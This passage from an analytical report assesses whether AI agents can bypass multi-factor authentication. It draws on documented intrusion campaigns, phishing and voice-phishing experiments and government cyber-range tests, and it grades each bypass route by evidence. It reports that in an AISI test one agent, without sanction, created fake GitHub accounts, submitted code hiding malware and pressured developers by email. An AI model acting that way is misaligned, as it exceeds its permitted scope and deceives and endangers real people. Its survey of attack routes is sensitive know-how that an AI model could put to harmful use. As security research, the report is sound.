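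Agents have also attacked employees' accounts directly, mostly without success. In October 2026, an ARTEX user whose activity overlapped with that of Storm-0940 attacked several software vendors. According to IntelFusions' summary of research by the security company Wiz, the agent sprayed passwords at Okta and Microsoft Entra ID accounts, concentrating on those of software engineers. It worked in bursts of 20 to 60 minutes, with a median gap of one second between attempts. If the mean gap was also about a second, each burst contained about 1,200 to 3,600 attempts.

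The agent also tried password-reset and account-recovery pages and looked for ways around single sign-on, which lets employees use one login for many applications. When one page began limiting its attempts, it moved to another. A fixed script could make as many guesses, but it would not usually read a company's website code to find other places to try.

Most of these attempts failed, many probably because the password was wrong. IntelFusions doesn't say how many attempts had the right password and then met a second factor, so the failures are poor evidence that MFA works.

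Figures from Storm-0940's wider campaign have the same limitation. Greig reports that Microsoft counted more than 111,000 failed logins on 11 October alone. Attackers made over 1,000 failed attempts on each of 48 accounts, and nearly 98% of all activity ended in a lockout. The lockouts may have protected many accounts, but they also kept the attackers from testing MFA, because a locked account doesn't prompt for a second factor.

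Storm-0940's older methods were harder to notice. Microsoft (2024) reports that the group used passwords obtained through a network of hijacked routers. In about 80% of cases, that network tried each account only once a day, which would not normally trigger a lockout. Working faster let the group attack far more organisations in 2026, but it also made the password guessing much easier to notice.

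The campaign that McCarthy and Ramati call ARTEX-Harvester combined attacks on people's accounts with attacks on machine credentials. They linked it with varying confidence to activity at more than a dozen organisations between late October and mid-November 2026. The operator tried stolen credentials, public sign-up pages, password resets and identity providers. The successful entry they describe in detail began with stolen repository credentials. They don't say whether these belonged to a person or a program, or whether using them involved a second factor.

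### An exploit for the second-factor check

Software flaws sometimes let an attacker sign in without the user's second factor. In May 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that criminals had an exploit for such a flaw, a logic error in a popular web-based tool for managing computer systems. Google has high confidence that the criminals used an AI model to help find the flaw and write the exploit, partly because the code included a made-up severity score (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

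The criminals probably still needed a valid password, because reports of the flaw describe a bypass of two-factor authentication, not of the whole sign-in. If so, the exploit left the password as an account's only protection. It would have been most useful to someone who already had many passwords, for example from leaks or from users who had never changed a default one.

This route also doesn't depend on the kind of second factor. A passkey can't protect an account if the tool never checks the passkey's signature. The attacker doesn't need to reach the victim or act before a code expires. One exploit can work on every vulnerable copy of the tool, which is presumably why the criminals planned to use it on a large scale.

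The attackers may never have managed to use the exploit. According to SiliconANGLE, mistakes in how they implemented it probably interfered with its use. Google told the tool's developer about the flaw, and a patch is now available. The patch protects everyone who installs it, whereas training people to recognise fake sign-in pages has to work for each employee individually.

The case is evidence that AI can help people find flaws in MFA software. People planned the attack and Google doesn't report a successful intrusion, so the case doesn't show an autonomous agent getting past MFA.

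### Why the known cases rarely involve MFA

Leaving out the exploit that Google reported, there are seven main cases:

| Case | How the attackers got in | Second factor | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Software flaws, then stolen credentials | Not reported | Chose targets and approved important steps |
| JADEPUFFER's ransomware attack | A known flaw in Langflow | Not reported | Unclear |
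| Storm-3168, June 2026 | Two compromised service principals | None to pass | Unclear |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Unknown flaws and stolen credentials | Not reported | Set up the test, but didn't order the attack |
| Storm-0940 and ConnectWise, October 2026 | Stolen application credentials | None to pass at the customers | Steered the tools |
| Secrets on GitHub, November 2026 | Application secrets in public code | None to pass | Used agents to find and exploit the secrets |
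| ARTEX-Harvester, autumn 2026 | Stolen repository credentials and a program's token | Not reported for the repositories | Ran the campaign |

None of the seven accounts describes an agent getting past an employee's second factor. It's tempting to conclude that agents can't do it, but seven cases are too few. Attackers bypassed or abused MFA in nearly a third of Cisco Talos' cases in the third quarter of 2025. If the true share for AI-driven attacks were also a third, the chance of finding no such case among seven would be

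(2/3)^7 ≈ 6%

This would be modest evidence that AI-driven attacks involve MFA less often than other attacks. But it counts silence about MFA as proof that nobody bypassed it. Only three of the seven cases clearly had no second factor to pass, and with three cases the chance is

(2/3)^3 ≈ 30%

Even these figures depend on the cases being independent and typical, which they aren't. JADEPUFFER appears twice, and three of the cases involve ARTEX. McCarthy and Ramati count twenty more related incidents that companies disclosed in about three weeks, so the pattern could soon look different.

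#### Which attacks get noticed

Investigators may also be more likely to recognise an agent when it avoids people's accounts. ARTEX-Harvester left labels such as "pentest" on its work, and McKerchar describes the Hugging Face attack as loud. An agent that quietly read one employee's mail through a stolen session would leave fewer clues, and investigators might record the intrusion as ordinary phishing.

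How often AI-driven attacks get past MFA also depends on which attacks count as AI-driven. The device-code phishing service EvilTokens, which Microsoft linked to over 12,000 compromised inboxes, used AI but relied on its victims to complete any second factor. EvilTokens isn't in the table because its customers ran the campaigns and much of the software followed a fixed sequence. Someone who counted it as AI-driven would conclude that such attacks get past MFA quite often.

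#### Easier ways in

The simplest explanation is that attackers choose the easiest way in, whether or not they use AI. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used the framework, including Storm-0940 and Salt Typhoon, and says they used it to speed up work they already did. A group that already relied on exposed applications and stolen secrets would naturally give its agents those tasks first.

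Attackers who don't use AI agents also choose accounts without MFA. Microsoft (2025) describes a campaign in which the ransomware group Storm-0501 used an administrator account that had no MFA and didn't belong to a person. This doesn't show that human attackers can't get past a second factor.

Attackers also used ARTEX against South Korean banks. *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's view that AI supplied the tools for these attacks but poor security let the attackers in. CrowdStrike sells security products, so it has an interest in this explanation, but it fits the other cases, since Langflow's flaw was already known and the secrets on GitHub were in public code.

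If attackers are choosing other routes because they are easier, closing those routes should push more attackers towards employees' accounts. If their agents can't pass a second factor, closing the routes should instead push attackers towards other software flaws or make them give up. The published cases mostly describe successful intrusions, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right. We would need evidence of what agents did when asked for a second factor after entering a correct password.

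Attackers' own exposed logs may provide that evidence. ARTEX originally left its control page open to the internet, often with a default password, and many operators never secured it. Wiz has used one operator's leaked logs to reconstruct both sides of an attack. Such logs could record an agent's failed attempts and what it chose to do next, which identity providers and incident responders don't normally see.

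## Which bypass routes an autonomous agent could follow

Published cases rarely describe what an agent did when it needed a second factor to sign in, so we have to judge indirectly how likely an agent is to bypass MFA. Each route requires certain capabilities, and researchers have tested AI models on some of them, mostly in experiments unrelated to MFA.

| Route | Who must act | Persuasion needed | Outside resources | Time limit | Who may notice a failed attempt |
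|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push fatigue | The account's owner | Often none for a simple approval, a message or call for number matching | Usually a valid password | Until the request expires | The owner |
| AiTM phishing | The owner | A message | A false site and a way to send messages | A minute or less for an app code | Email filters, the owner |
| Token replay | Nobody | None | A stolen token | Until the token expires | The service |
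| Device-code phishing | The owner | A message | A way to send messages | 15 minutes from the request for a code | Email filters, the owner |
| SIM swap | The carrier's staff | A call or a shop visit | A SIM card, sometimes a false document | Until the victim gets her number back | The carrier |
| Help-desk reset | The help desk | A call | Usually the password | Until the owner regains access | The help desk |
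| Recovery by email | Often nobody | Often none | Control of the mailbox | From none to a two-week wait | The owner, if she sees the warnings |

Of these demands, timing is the easiest for software to meet. A person relaying a login by hand has to hurry to use an authenticator code, but a program passes it on at once. A language model may be slow to choose its next step, but that hardly matters if it can start an ordinary program for the time-sensitive part. Rented relaying services already include such programs.

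Outside resources such as rented phishing services are harder for an agent to get, because they cost money and sometimes require an introduction. A person can arrange the agent's access in advance.

Agents can also get some resources, such as new accounts, themselves. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that agents in one of its tests were acting against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) calls this behaviour unsanctioned. The agents had access to the open internet, and AISI had disabled some safety filters. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, one agent got past GitHub's sign-up checks, created several fake accounts and submitted code that hid malware. It used a second account to vouch for the code and pressed the developers by email to accept it. Another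 GitHub user spotted the malicious code.

A free GitHub account is much easier to get than a SIM card, and the agent wasn't trying to get past MFA. But it did acquire false identities and write to strangers without a person directing it to, and several of the routes in the table require both steps.

The last column matters more for an agent than for a careful human attacker, because an agent can make thousands of attempts. An unexpected approval request signals to the owner that someone has her password. An attempt with an expired token usually leads back to the sign-in page, so the owner may not notice the failed attempt.

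### How often people click on AI-written emails

Of the demands in the table, researchers have studied written persuasion most. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment with 101 participants in four groups. For one group, an AI tool gathered information about each person and wrote them a personalized email. About 54% of that group clicked the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts. The share was 56% when a person helped the AI and 12% for arbitrary phishing emails.

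With only about 25 people in each group, a measured rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. The experiment shows fairly clearly that the AI's emails worked better than arbitrary ones, but it can't show that AI and experts are equally good.

PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* quotes the same 54% and 12% from Microsoft's 2025 report. The figures match too closely to be a coincidence, so they probably come from the same experiment and are not independent evidence from Microsoft's customers.

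*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower figure from a far larger experiment, in which 7,741 employees of a German university were sent emails as part of its phishing training. Given an email address, the researchers' software searched the web, wrote a short profile of the person and composed an email to suit it. For comparison, a senior researcher wrote 100 personal emails by hand, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. Everyone else got one of two generic emails.

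| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by a researcher | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |

Czybik and colleagues report a click rate of 10.0% for AI-personalised emails because they divided by the number of emails sent, whereas they calculated the other rates from the number delivered. They conclude that personalisation almost tripled the click rate.

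That probably overstates the effect, because most of the generic emails went to employees about whom the web search had found nothing, and these people clicked less. The researchers also sent generic emails to about 600 employees who did have public information, and their click rates averaged about 7% for the AI's email and 5% for the human one. Among comparable people, personalisation raised clicks by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.

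More information about a person didn't help the AI either. Employees with the longest profiles clicked on 6.3% of the personalized emails it wrote, compared with more than 12% for those with short or medium profiles. Emails based on the longest profiles used slightly less of the personal detail, and people with a large public presence may also be more careful.

Real attackers might do better or worse. The university had let the emails through its spam filter, which raised the click rates, but it had also warned employees that an exercise was coming. The researchers used fairly small models that could run on their own machines, and made little effort to optimise them. Click rates also depend on the organisation. Czybik and colleagues cite a study by Weinz and colleagues, with 36,699 participants, in which generic AI-written emails got click rates above 30%, particularly at smaller companies.

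For an attacker who works in bulk, the cost and time per click are the more important results. Personalising an email with AI cost about 3 cents, or about 30 cents per click. The human researcher needed 11 hours and 40 minutes to get 24 clicks, or about half an hour per click. The human emails were more than twice as effective, but the AI produced almost 14 times as many clicks in total.

### From the click to the second factor

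In the university experiment, an employee who clicked landed on a page explaining that the email was part of a training exercise. Nobody entered a password or approved a request. For AiTM phishing, the chance that an email leads to a session is

P(session) = P(click) × P(password after click) × P(second factor after password)

and the experiments measure only the first term.

BigBear 2.0, the rented relaying service that CloudSEK investigated, gives a rough idea of the other two. Its control panel held 5,137 records, 1,032 passwords and 474 complete sign-ins. If each record is one visitor and each password came from a different person, about 20% of visitors entered a password, and about 46% of those completed MFA. Combining these figures with the university's click rate gives

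10.4% × 20% × 46% ≈ 1%

so 10,000 delivered emails would produce about 1,000 clicks and 100 sessions. The calculation mixes a German university with a criminal service's victims, and the true figure could be several times higher or lower. Even so, a click rate clearly isn't a rate of account compromise. Against accounts that accept only passkeys, the last term would be close to zero.

Device-code phishing would need its own figures, because a victim who is already signed in may only have to enter a code and confirm.

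Researchers stop at the click on a phishing link, or before it, partly because of ethics. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) avoided sending AI-written emails to their intended targets for this reason. Instead, one group of participants rated how suspicious three AI-written emails seemed, and another group rated three real phishing emails. Each set also included two harmless emails. These ratings help show whether an email looks convincing, but someone who finds it plausible may still ignore it. Persuading a volunteer to complete a sign-in for an attacker would put a real account at risk, unless the researchers set up a fake one.

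### AI voices on the phone

Getting past number matching, SIM swaps and help-desk resets often require a conversation. Until recently that made them hard to do at scale, because a human caller can deal with only one person at a time.

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) tested ViKing, a voice phishing ("vishing") system that uses ordinary commercial AI services to hold phone conversations without a human operator. The researchers recruited 240 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Among those who had not been warned about the risks of disclosing information, 77% gave sensitive information to the AI caller.

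The 77% is evidence that an AI system can conduct the conversation, but it's a poor estimate of how many employees would give up a login code. The participants had volunteered for a study and probably expected a call. An employee at work may be busy, or may know that the IT department never phones about passwords. Staff at a carrier or help desk are also supposed to follow rules.

Listening for signs of an AI voice may not protect people much. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), participants couldn't reliably distinguish AI-generated phishing calls from human recordings. They often took breathing and hesitation as signs of a person, although the AI clips included both, and they called some of the real people robotic. However, the study used recordings rather than live conversations, and it didn't test whether participants would do what the caller asked. Recognising an AI voice may not help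 much either, since banks and phone companies already make legitimate automated calls.

Figures from real attacks don't fill the gap. One of the key figures in Microsoft's 2026 report is the share of voice phishing attacks that kept the victim on the line long enough for social engineering to begin. This measures an even earlier stage than a click, and a victim who listens for several minutes can still hang up without giving anything away.

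Paubox's *Teams vishing attempts hit ten times last year's baseline* (2026), citing Microsoft's data, reports that malicious calls through Microsoft Teams rose by 31% from April to May 2026 and by another 27% in June, to nearly ten times the level of mid-2025. The figures don't include the share of callers that were AI or the share of calls that succeeded. Human criminals with better scripts or more staff could also have caused the rise.

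In the Princeton test of US carriers, most SIM swap calls succeeded even though the callers got most questions wrong, which suggests that a caller may not need to be very persuasive. An AI voice could presumably have given the same answers, but nobody has published such a test with an AI caller.

### What the laboratory intrusions tested

Models have become very good at attacking simulated company networks, but that doesn't necessarily mean they can get past MFA. AISI's best-known simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model averaged 16. In later tests, according to AISI, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded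 in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

In a summary of its annual report, Microsoft (2026) mentions that two models completed a 32-step attack and adds that AISI independently reached a similar finding. These are probably the same tests, since the number of steps and the two models match.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the steps as a mixture of reconnaissance, exploiting flaws, stealing credentials, moving between machines, reverse engineering and securing further access. None of these descriptions includes an MFA challenge or a simulated employee who could answer one. AISI also explains that its simulated attacks begin once the attacker has access to the network, so the model never has to break in from outside. The result therefore does not show whether the model could get past MFA.

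The simulation also had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alert. In a real company, a model that tried every password it found might soon lock the accounts it was targeting.

A harder simulation, Zero Energy, followed in December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had not deliberately built a route through the network. It had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, which would hinder members of the public using these models.

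Zero Energy is a fictional research company whose network has several of the protections that The Last Ones lacked. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists single sign-on, encrypted or signed internal traffic, automated protection on each machine and a separate workstation for administrators. The models had to recover the scrambled password for the research systems' chief administrator account. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

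Zorz doesn't say whether the single sign-on system required a second factor. The network had no real users and no cloud identity provider, so the test couldn't show whether a model can persuade an employee to approve a request or get past a provider's risk checks. The network also had no security team watching for intruders.

Agents seem to be best at finding another way in, and the models found one that AISI had not intended. A mistake in the network router's setup let them disguise their connections as internal ones and reach protected services without first breaking into the machines in between. If a real company's network has a similar mistake, an agent may never need an employee's second factor.

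RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one model in its tests saved time and money by using progress a different model had already made on the same system. An agent that finds an earlier intruder's access could perhaps do the same in a real company.

Both AISI and RAND, a US research organisation, want future tests to include active defenders. To measure how well MFA blocks automated intrusion, a test would also need simulated employees who can approve, refuse or report a request, and an identity provider that reacts to repeated failures.

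### Grading the routes

The table below uses three grades. "Shown in practice" means that attackers' agents have used the route against real organisations, even if a person ran the campaign. "Plausible with resources supplied by people" means that software has done the attacker's part of the work, or something very close to it, but an agent would need a person to provide resources such as a password, a token or a rented service. "Not shown" means that, for at least one essential step, every known example was carried out by a person.

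| Route | Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Token replay, using a program's token | Shown in practice | An ARTEX operator used one program's token to create more powerful programs |
| Token replay, using an employee's session | Plausible with resources supplied by people | BigBear 2.0 uses captured sessions in bulk, and criminals sell stolen ones |
| Device-code phishing | Plausible with resources supplied by people | EvilTokens automated the request for a code, the wait for approval and much of the mailbox search |
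| AiTM phishing | Plausible with resources supplied by people | Tycoon2FA automated the relay, and AI-written emails got clicks from about 10% of university staff |
| Push fatigue, simple approval | Plausible with resources supplied by people | Duo users accepted 5% of attacks, and an agent has sprayed passwords at Okta and Microsoft accounts |
| Push fatigue, number matching | Not shown | Human callers have read the number to victims |
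| Recovery by email | Plausible with resources supplied by people | Researchers regained 26 of 71 accounts through the mailbox, and an agent has tried recovery pages |
| Help-desk reset | Not shown | Human callers persuaded service desks to reset factors at several Okta customers |
| SIM swap | Not shown | Human callers succeeded in 39 of 50 test calls in 2019 |

The only route with the highest grade doesn't get past a person's second factor, because the token belonged to a program.

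Routes in the middle grade vary widely in difficulty. Replaying an employee's session is the easiest, because nobody has to be deceived at the time and the agent only has to act before the session ends. A person who buys stolen tokens and gives them to an agent has already removed most of the difficulty. Device-code phishing requires the victim to do more than AiTM phishing does, but the attacker needs less equipment because the victim signs in on the provider's own page.

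An agent with access to a user's mailbox could try to recover the account by email: it could read the site's instructions, request a reset and answer simple questions from support staff. The agent that tried recovery pages in October 2026 mostly failed, but the published report doesn't suggest that it controlled the mailboxes involved.

Routes graded "not shown" may still be possible. Number matching is probably the closest to moving up a grade, since ViKing could already hold a conversation in 2024 and a program can copy the number from the real sign-in page. But there is no evidence yet that an AI caller can get a wary employee to type that number into her phone. A SIM swap in a shop is much further off, because an agent can't hand over an identity card.

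### What 10,000 passwords would yield

Suppose an agent has valid passwords for 10,000 accounts, all protected by MFA. Two measured failure rates give very different results:

10,000 × 1.44% = 144 compromised accounts

10,000 × 24% = 2,400 compromised accounts

The 1.44% is Microsoft's 2022 figure for accounts with leaked passwords. The 24% is the share of text-message challenges that targeted attackers passed in Google's 2018 data. The same attackers passed 10% of approval requests, and that rate would give 1,000 accounts.

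An agent could do better or worse than these numbers imply. Many attackers in Microsoft's sample probably gave up when they met a challenge after entering the password, so an agent that tried another route each time could do better. But about two-thirds of the accounts in that sample seem to have used text-message codes, and an agent could do worse against number matching or passkeys.

The Google figure is even less suitable because it counts challenges rather than accounts and covers only known victims of targeted attacks, whom the attackers had picked and worked on individually. There is no reason to assume that the targets of an agent with 10,000 passwords would be as valuable or as easy to deceive as those victims.

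The attacks in both samples also predate rented device-code phishing and the kind of agents that attackers use now.

The example is more useful for showing how much depends on effort per account. If a targeted attempt takes a person one hour, attacking all 10,000 accounts takes 10,000 hours, or about five working years. A human attacker would therefore choose a few promising accounts and leave the rest. If an agent could match the targeted attackers on only a tenth of the accounts, and did as well as the 2022 attackers on the others, the total would be

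1,000 × 24% + 9,000 × 1.44% ≈ 370

That is more than twice as many as 144, even though nine-tenths of the accounts are no easier to enter than before.

### Cheap attempts and visible failures

One reason to expect MFA to remain a serious obstacle is that most of these routes still depend on another person's action. An employee has to approve the request, enter the code or believe the caller, or a carrier has to transfer the phone number. An agent can prepare these attempts more quickly, but it can't make an employee respond, and she may be asleep, busy or suspicious.

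Recorded attacks fit this view. Microsoft reports that AI-orchestrated activity remains rare and that people still direct most complex intrusions in important ways. It saw some AI-orchestrated intrusions that resembled JADEPUFFER's, and in these the attackers consistently got in through exposed services with known flaws. This suggests that other routes were easier, but it doesn't show that MFA stopped anyone.

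Rented services can also be disrupted, which would stop any agent that depends on them. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) describes Tycoon2FA's recovery from the March 2026 seizure as slow. More than 40% of its new web addresses that quarter were Russian, which Microsoft attributes to the search for replacement hosting.

The opposing view is that an agent doesn't need to persuade most people if each attempt costs almost nothing. The university experiment supports this, because the AI's emails were less effective than the researcher's but still produced far more clicks. In PC Gamer's account of the 2025 report, Microsoft estimates that automation could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable by applying targeted methods to thousands of people. This estimate isn't evidence that criminals have made such profits, but the thousands of inboxes linked to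 EvilTokens show that AI-assisted phishing can already work in bulk.

The disagreement largely comes down to how quickly failures give the attacker away. Suppose each attempt on one company has a chance s of success and a chance a of causing an alarm that ends the campaign there. If attempts are independent, the expected number of compromised accounts is about

s / a

With a success rate (s) of 1.44% and an alarm rate (a) of 1%, the attacker gets between one and two accounts on average before the alarm, and has about a 59% chance of getting at least one. If the alarm rate is 10%, that chance falls to about 13%. If the success rate is 24%, the chance is about 76% even with a 10% alarm rate.

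The alarm rates are invented, but they show why attempts that take little effort don't automatically produce many break-ins. An agent that tries a company's accounts one after another also gives defenders more chances to react. Reducing the effort per attempt helps the attacker a great deal if nobody reads the reports of suspicious activity, but much less if defenders respond to the first one by resetting passwords and ending sessions.

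An attacker can avoid some alarms by approaching only a few people at each company. The "code of conduct" campaign in April 2026 targeted about 35,000 people at 13,000 organisations, or fewer than three per organisation on average. Identity and email providers see attempts across many companies, so they are better placed than any single company to recognise the pattern and block it for everyone.

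BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of the phishing experiment's researchers work, advises organisations to assume that personalised phishing will eventually compromise some accounts, and to apply their existing containment measures more rigorously. Fast containment matters because an intruder can register a new second factor within minutes.
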